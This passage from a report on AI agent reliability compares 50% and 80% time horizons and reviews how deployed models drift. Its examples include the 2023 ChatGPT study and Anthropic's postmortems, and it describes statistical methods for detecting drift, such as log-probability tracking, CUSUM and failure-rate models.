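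The manager may not notice the improvement, however, if the company starts giving better agents longer jobs. An agent succeeds at only half of the tasks at its 50% horizon, however long that horizon becomes. The manager may also find wrong reports no easier to spot, because discrimination has improved so little.

### Has the gap between the 50% and 80% horizons widened?

METR describes the trends in its 50% and 80% horizons as very similar and expects horizons at higher success rates to follow them. The figures for individual models look less reassuring. The table combines figures for o3 and GPT-5 from a forum post, *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), with figures for an older and a newer Claude model.

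| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 minutes | 15 minutes | 3.9 |
| o3 | 1 hour 32 minutes | 20 minutes | 4.6 |
| GPT-5 | 2 hours 17 minutes | 25 minutes | 5.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 hours | just over 1 hour | about 11 |

The 50% horizon grew about twelvefold from the first row to the last, while the 80% horizon grew only about fourfold. The comparison is rough because the figures for Opus 4.6 come from the revised test and the others from the original one. If the ratio between the two horizons really has tripled, the length of task that agents can do dependably has grown much more slowly than the headline 50% figure.

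Most of the widening depends on how Opus 4.6 did on very short tasks. When METR altered the data so that the model never failed a task of under 15 minutes, the ratio was only a little over four, close to Claude 3.7 Sonnet's. Both of Opus 4.6's horizons in that version are eight or nine times as long as Sonnet's.

Nguyen and Fithian provide another reason for doubt. If success declines with the same slope for every model, the ratio between a model's two horizons is also the same for every model. They confirmed, on 11 of 12 measures, METR's finding that a shared slope predicts held-out results better than separate slopes. Separate slopes should have predicted better if the models' slopes differed much. Small differences could still be real, because a separate slope for each model is hard to estimate precisely.

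The failures on short tasks did happen, however, and they matter to users. An agent might fail some runs for reasons unrelated to task length, such as misreading the instructions, and otherwise follow a curve with a slope of 0.6. Without such failures, the ratio between its horizons would be 5.0. If they affected one run in ten, the ratio would be 8.5, and if they affected one in eight, even on tasks that take a person seconds, it would be 11. METR describes failures on trivial tasks as occasional, so a ratio of 11 is probably too high.

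A much lower rate of failures unrelated to task length would hardly affect the gap between the 50% and 80% horizons, but it could still rule out some uses. If 2% of runs failed regardless of task length, the ratio between the two horizons would be 5.3, which is too close to 5.0 to tell apart with METR's data. But the agent would have no 99% horizon, because it would fail at least 2% of the time on even the shortest tasks. Similar trends at 50% and 80% are therefore weak support for METR's expectation about higher success rates.

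The same uncertainty affects estimates for current models. If GPT-6 Astra has a 50% horizon of 40 hours, its 80% horizon would be about eight hours with a 50%-to-80% ratio of five and less than four hours with a ratio of 11. OpenAI's internal success rates also imply a widening gap between the two horizons, but its data contain no tasks near the 80% horizon.

### Models and claims beyond the data

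The two series share few of the newest models. Of the four that Rabanser and colleagues added in 2026, only Gemini 3.1 Pro appears among METR's published additions to its older chart. METR lists GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, the two that became no more reliable on GAIA, among the models without a horizon, so the chart cannot show whether they could do longer tasks. METR also warns against treating the chart as a complete record of the most capable models.

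The reliability series ends in May 2026. It does not include Claude Opus 4.8, which Princeton University's team had not yet had a chance to test, and it predates GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2. The finding that reliability lags behind accuracy therefore covers only models from 2024 to early 2026. Later models could be much more consistent or could show the same lag.

METR's older tasks can still show how quickly time horizons grew up to spring 2026, but they cannot rank models with horizons above 16 hours. The longer tasks extend the series to current models, but they do not settle whether repeated runs agree more often than they used to. METR could investigate this by using the repeated runs it already collects to plot outcome consistency against release date, separately for short, medium and long tasks. This would show whether newer models have become more consistent on software work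 or are just as inconsistent, but on longer tasks.

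## Does a deployed agent stay as reliable as it was when tested?

A success rate describes an agent as it was during the test. Customers may then use the product for months while its behaviour changes, which engineers call drift. The cause can be hard to find because the product's name often stays the same. For example, the sales manager's agent might start getting totals wrong because its provider has installed a new version of the model, or because a developer has changed its instructions or default settings. The cause might also be a serving fault, a problem in the machines or software that run the model for customers. Or the agent might be unchanged but its data different, perhaps because the finance department has added a new invoice status. Going back to the old model would fix the errors only if the new version had caused them.

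### ChatGPT in March and June 2023

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) is an early and much-discussed study of drift. It compared how the March and June versions of each model behind ChatGPT answered the same questions. The table shows some of the results for GPT-4.

| Test | March | June |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding whether a number is prime | 84.0% | 51.1% |
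| Programs that passed their tests as delivered | 52% | 10% |
| The same programs with any surrounding text removed | 52% | 70% |
| Questions on a medical licensing exam | 86.6% | 82.4% |
| Questions answered by a search agent | 1.2% | 37.8% |

The June version's programming score collapsed because it put formatting marks around its code, although it was told to return only code, and the testing software rejected the result. Format also explains some of the search agent's low score in March. In one case the model found the right answer but did not write it in the form the scaffold required, so the scaffold returned an error.

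A small change in an average can hide a larger change in behaviour. GPT-4's exam score fell by about four points, but 12.2% of its answers changed, so as many as 8% of the questions could have gone from right to wrong while others went from wrong to right. Some changes between versions are random variation, and Chen and colleagues checked for this on a set of opinion questions. The March and June versions of GPT-3.5 gave different answers to 27% of them, but when the same version answered twice, only 2.8% of the answers differed for March and 7.0% for June.

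In *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, a reply to the first version of the study, Narayanan and Kapoor pointed out that all 500 numbers in the arithmetic test were prime. When they added 500 composite numbers, the March version of GPT-4 almost always answered "prime" and the June version almost always answered "composite". Neither version was really checking for divisors, so the apparent loss of ability was a change in the model's usual guess.

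The figures in the table come from a revised study with equal numbers of primes and composites. Always giving the same answer would score 50% there, but the March version scored 84%. The choice of composites probably explains the disagreement. Narayanan and Kapoor used only products of two primes with no factor below 30. The revised study drew composites at random from between 1,000 and 20,000, and 56% of the composites in that range are even. The March version could have recognised the easy composites and guessed "prime" for the rest.

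Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish capability, which a model acquires in a long and expensive first stage of training, from behaviour, which developers adjust regularly with cheaper fine-tuning. The programming results support this distinction, since the June code was at least as good once the extra text was removed. They also stress that a change in behaviour can break a product as badly as a loss of capability. The distinction mainly affects the remedy, because when only behaviour has changed, a new prompt or a more tolerant scaffold may restore the old performance.

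### Serving faults at Anthropic in 2025

In August and September 2025, three overlapping bugs lowered the quality of some of Claude's responses. According to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, the first bug began on 5 August and sent 0.8% of requests for the model Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer inputs. A routine change in how the company spread its traffic then raised that share, which peaked at 16% during one hour on 31 August.

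The other two bugs affected how the software picked tokens. One occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context, so a reply in English might contain a Thai word. The other sometimes discarded the most probable token. Engineers had unknowingly been suppressing that bug since December 2024 with a workaround for a related problem, and it surfaced when they removed the workaround. Anthropic did not publish what share of requests these two bugs affected.

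A bug of this kind can seriously harm some users with little effect on the average success rate. If a misrouted request succeeded 60% of the time instead of 80%, misrouting 0.8% of requests would lower the overall success rate by 0.16 percentage points, and misrouting 16% would lower it by only 3.2 points. Yet about 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message misrouted, and because the routing was "sticky", later messages in an affected conversation tended to go to the wrong server too.

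Anthropic's evaluations did not detect the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. The company admits it relied too heavily on noisy evaluations. User complaints were hard to interpret because symptoms varied between platforms, and privacy rules limited engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong. Anthropic now plans to run quality tests continuously on the systems that serve customers, where a routing error would show up.

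### Claude Code in spring 2026

Six months later, Claude Code users complained again. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes in the product around the model.

| Change | In effect |
|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium | 4 March to 7 April |
| Bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning | 26 March to 10 April |
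| Instruction to keep final responses to 100 words or fewer | 16 to 20 April |

Customers who used the same models directly through the API were not affected. Anthropic does not report what share of requests or users any of the three affected, so this account is less informative about scale than the one from 2025.

The company's tests failed to prevent the problems for different reasons. They had shown that medium effort gave slightly worse results, but Anthropic judged that faster responses were worth it. Most users kept the new default, and enough complained that the company reversed it. Anthropic writes that it never intentionally degrades its models. That is true of the models themselves, but this change deliberately traded some quality for speed.

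The bug appeared only in sessions that had been idle for more than an hour. The software was supposed to delete old reasoning once, when the user returned, but it kept deleting reasoning at every turn, so Claude had less and less record of why it had made its earlier choices. The change passed human and automated code reviews and several kinds of tests. Two unrelated experiments made the bug harder to reproduce inside the company, and finding the cause took more than a week.

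Anthropic tested the length limit for several weeks and saw no sign of harm. It then ran a broader set of evaluations, removing lines from the instructions to see each line's effect, and one evaluation showed a 3% drop.

### Tracking models from outside

Customers who suspect drift usually cannot see what a provider has changed. One way to check is to repeat a large test, but this is expensive. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) mentions a project that tested five models four times a day and stopped after 40 days because it cost $5 a day.

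Their own method costs about 14 cents a year for hourly checks of one model. It sends a single letter, "x", and asks for one token in reply, along with the probabilities the model gave to the likeliest tokens. These vary a little from request to request, so the method averages the logarithms of the probabilities over many requests and compares the averages from two periods:

difference = average over tokens of |mean log-probability before − mean log-probability after|

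To test whether a difference could be due to chance, the researchers mix the responses from both periods, split them at random many times, and count how often a random split gives a difference at least as large as the observed one. In trials on small open models, the method could detect a single additional training step.

Chauvin and colleagues then checked 189 endpoints (addresses where a provider serves a particular model) every hour for over four months. They found 37 suspected unannounced changes, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. Of these, 34 affected models with downloadable weights, which customers might expect to be the most stable. They found none at OpenAI's 19 endpoints, but with only 6.9 endpoint-years of data, the true rate there could still be as high as 0.43 per endpoint per year. No provider confirmed a change, though Nebius replied that it makes changes regularly.

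The method works only where a provider reveals token probabilities, which 23% of the endpoints on one large marketplace did. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) describes a method that needs only the text of the replies. It searches for prompts that leave the model close to a tie between possible outputs, so that even a slight change in the model alters how often each appears. Neither method shows whether a change made the model better or worse, so an alarm is a reason to run a proper test.

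### Repeated tests in 2026

Some researchers have repeated whole experiments after weeks or months. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports that Kirgis and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, under the same API name. By the second test, the balance between harmful and helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed. The provider can update the model behind that name, so a new version is a likely cause.

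A dated version of a model is supposed to stay fixed, but *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) reports that one changed. The experiment measured how strongly GPT-4o's judgements as an evaluator influenced agents that adapt to them. The effect averaged 1.18 over eight runs in May 2026 and was exactly zero in all eight in June. The paper concludes that OpenAI must have updated the model without announcing it. The difference is far too large to be chance, but exact zeros could also come from a fault in the experiment, such as the software failing to read replies.

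Other models have been stable. Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, sent identical prompts about moral dilemmas days or weeks apart. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave the same answer 97.5% of the time after four weeks, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 98.8% of the time after two weeks. GPT-5.6 Luna gave the same answer only 85.6% of the time. But its average position hardly moved, and agreement was no higher after three days than after two weeks, which fits random variation between runs better than drift.

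Comparing single runs can easily confuse a real change in an agent with chance variation. In *Test Before You Deploy* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4 wrote a database function that passed every test one day, and the version it wrote the next day failed one. The paper suggests a silent change in the provider's systems, but one failure could just as well be due to chance.

### When only the world changes

An agent can become less reliable even if nobody changes it, because its surroundings change. Pan and colleagues list new users, revised policies, updated document collections and altered tool interfaces among the causes. A sudden rise in tool errors, or runs that take more steps than usual, can be a warning sign.

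Most of the evidence comes from simulated changes, such as those Rabanser et al. and Raj et al. made to data formats and tools. Neither study followed a live product as its surroundings changed, so nobody knows how quickly this kind of drift usually builds up.

Testers can look for the cause of a drop in reliability by running the agent on both stored and live copies of the same tasks. If the success rate falls on both, the product has probably changed. If it falls only on the live tasks, the likely cause is a change in a website or database. Someone also has to keep the answer key for the live tasks up to date, or the agent will seem to fail whenever the correct answer changes.

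### How small a drop can a daily test detect?

*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* criticises earlier drift studies for not stating the smallest change they could have detected. For a success rate, that change depends on the number of runs. At 80% success, a daily test of 50 tasks has a standard error of √(0.8 × 0.2/50), or 5.7 points, so an unchanged agent will often score 75% one day and 85% the next. Testers need about 1,100 independent runs in each period to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in the true success rate from 80% to 75%, at the usual 5% significance level. At 50 runs a day, that is 22 days before the drop and 22 days after it.

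Using the same tasks every day reduces this number, as it does when comparing two agents, because only the variation between runs remains. With *p* for the chance of success on each task, the approximate number is:

runs per period = 1,100 × (mean of p(1 − p)) / 0.16

For an agent with an outcome consistency of 0.8, the mean of p(1 − p) is 0.05, so about 340 runs in each period are enough, which is a week of daily tests. The saving depends on how consistent the agent is. The hypothetical agent A would still need 1,100 runs. Agent B never varies on a task, so any difference between periods would be a real change.

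A fixed set of tasks can reveal only changes that affect those tasks. For instance, a test that starts a new session for each task would never have triggered the Claude Code bug, which occurred only in sessions left idle for an hour.

*Marginlab Tracks Claude Code Opus 4.6 Drift* describes an independent tracker that runs 50 coding tasks a day in Claude Code and combines the results by week and month for a steadier estimate. In *I tracked Claude Code and Codex pass-rates for 95 days*, Brown reports that Claude Code's success rate rose from about 54% with Opus 4.6 to 65% with Opus 4.7, then fell to about 52% on the latest day. OpenAI's Codex stayed between 54% and 58% through three model versions.

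Brown calls the recent fall significant at the 5% level, but testing an unchanged agent at that level every day for 95 days would produce about five false alarms. If Brown's tracker also runs 50 tasks a day, a score of 52% is just under two standard errors below 65%. A whole week at 52% would be strong evidence of a real decline, but Brown gives a figure only for the last day. Brown also sells a service that lets customers switch between models, which gives Brown an interest in showing that models drift.

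### Sequential detection

Factories have long needed to detect when a machine starts producing more defective parts, without stopping the line for every unlucky batch. Pan and colleagues recommend monitoring AI systems the same way. A sequential method accumulates evidence from day to day instead of judging each day separately. A common version is the cumulative sum, or CUSUM.

Suppose an agent normally fails 10 of 50 daily tasks, and its owner wants to know if this rises to 12.5, which would mean a success rate of 75%. The midpoint is 11.25, and the running total is:

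today's total = yesterday's total + today's failures − 11.25, or zero if that is negative

While the agent is working normally, the total keeps falling back to zero. If failures increase, the total climbs, and the owner investigates when it passes a threshold. With a threshold of 13, the method would raise a false alarm about once a year and detect a drop to 75% after about ten days on average. A drop to 60%, or 20 failures a day, would take the total to 8.75 on the first day and 17.5 on the second, triggering the alarm that day.

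These delays assume that each day's tasks are new. If the tasks stay the same and outcome consistency is 0.8, the owner can lower the threshold without causing more false alarms, and would detect the drop to 75% in roughly four days. False alarms will be more common if bad days come in groups, for example because of an outage. Pan and colleagues advise choosing the method according to how serious a false alarm and late detection would be. An agent that can delete records justifies a lower threshold than one that drafts summaries.

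### Counting failures in use

A company can also monitor failures in real work. To calculate a failure rate, it has to divide the number of failures by exposure, the amount of use in which failures could have occurred. Pan and colleagues illustrate this with self-driving cars tested on public roads in California from December 2017 to November 2019. They count disengagements, in which a car left autonomous mode, as failures and use mileage as the exposure.

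| Company | Disengagements | Per 1,000 miles | Monthly change in rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 224 | 0.083 | −2.1% |
| Cruise | 154 | 0.120 | −7.0% |
| Pony AI | 43 | 0.225 | −13.6% |
| Zoox | 58 | 0.593 | +0.8% |

Waymo had the most disengagements but the lowest rate, because its cars drove much further. The monthly changes come from a model in which the rate rises or falls by a constant percentage:

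expected failures in month t = miles driven × e^(a + bt)

Failures often cluster, which makes a trend less certain than the usual formula for counts implies. Multiplying the standard error by √φ corrects for this, where φ is the ratio of the actual variance to the variance the formula assumes. For Waymo, φ was about 2. After the correction, Waymo's improvement was no longer distinguishable from zero, but the improvements at Cruise and Pony AI were still distinguishable from zero.

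Pan and colleagues suggest measuring an agent's exposure in task-hours or tool calls. But if an update makes an agent use twice as many tool calls per task, its failures per call will halve even if it fails just as many tasks. Counting failures per completed or attempted task would avoid this problem, provided the tasks stay similar.

Lists of AI incidents don't record how much agents were used, so we can't calculate a failure rate from them. Suppose a public list contains 50 agent failures one year and 100 the next. The failure rate doubled if agent use stayed the same, but fell by a third if use tripled. The share of failures that get reported may also have changed. Pan and colleagues therefore use incident lists to study the causes of failures but not to estimate how often they happen.

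### Updates as repairs

Reliability-growth models track a product's failure rate as engineers find and fix its faults. Pan and colleagues propose treating every update to an AI system as a repair, whether it retrains the model, changes the instructions or tightens permissions. The company records each update's date and version, then compares failure rates before and after it.

For example, an agent might fail 30 times in 10,000 tasks before an update and 20 times in the next 10,000. The observed failure rate has fallen by a third, but the 95% interval for the ratio of the new rate to the old runs from 0.38 to 1.17, so the update may have had no effect. Clustered failures would widen the interval. The company also needs to know when the product changed, and it won't if the provider updates a model without announcing it.

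An update to an agent can fix one fault and introduce another, as the change to Claude Code's length instructions did. *Test Before You Deploy* therefore groups tests by type of risk. In its tests of switching between Claude models, database and login functions remained stable, but tasks with structured output often broke.

### When to test again

An update to any part of an agent is a reason to retest whatever it affects. *AI Assurance* (2026) describes changing the model and the prompt together as the riskiest kind of update, and recommends testing each change separately before testing them together. Anthropic introduced its length limit on the same day as Opus 4.7, so a user who noticed worse code could easily have blamed the new model.

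Anthropic now runs a broad set of evaluations for each model whenever it changes Claude Code's instructions. It has also promised to gradually release changes that might reduce quality, to observe them for longer, and to have more of its staff use the same version of Claude Code as customers.

Customers can ask for a dated version of a model and rerun their own tests before moving to another. This only delays the change, because providers eventually withdraw old versions. Serving faults and changes in the world can also affect an agent's reliability while the version number stays the same, so customers need scheduled tests as well. The sales manager's company could ask the agent the same 50 questions every week, and retest it immediately if tool errors rise or someone alters the sales database.
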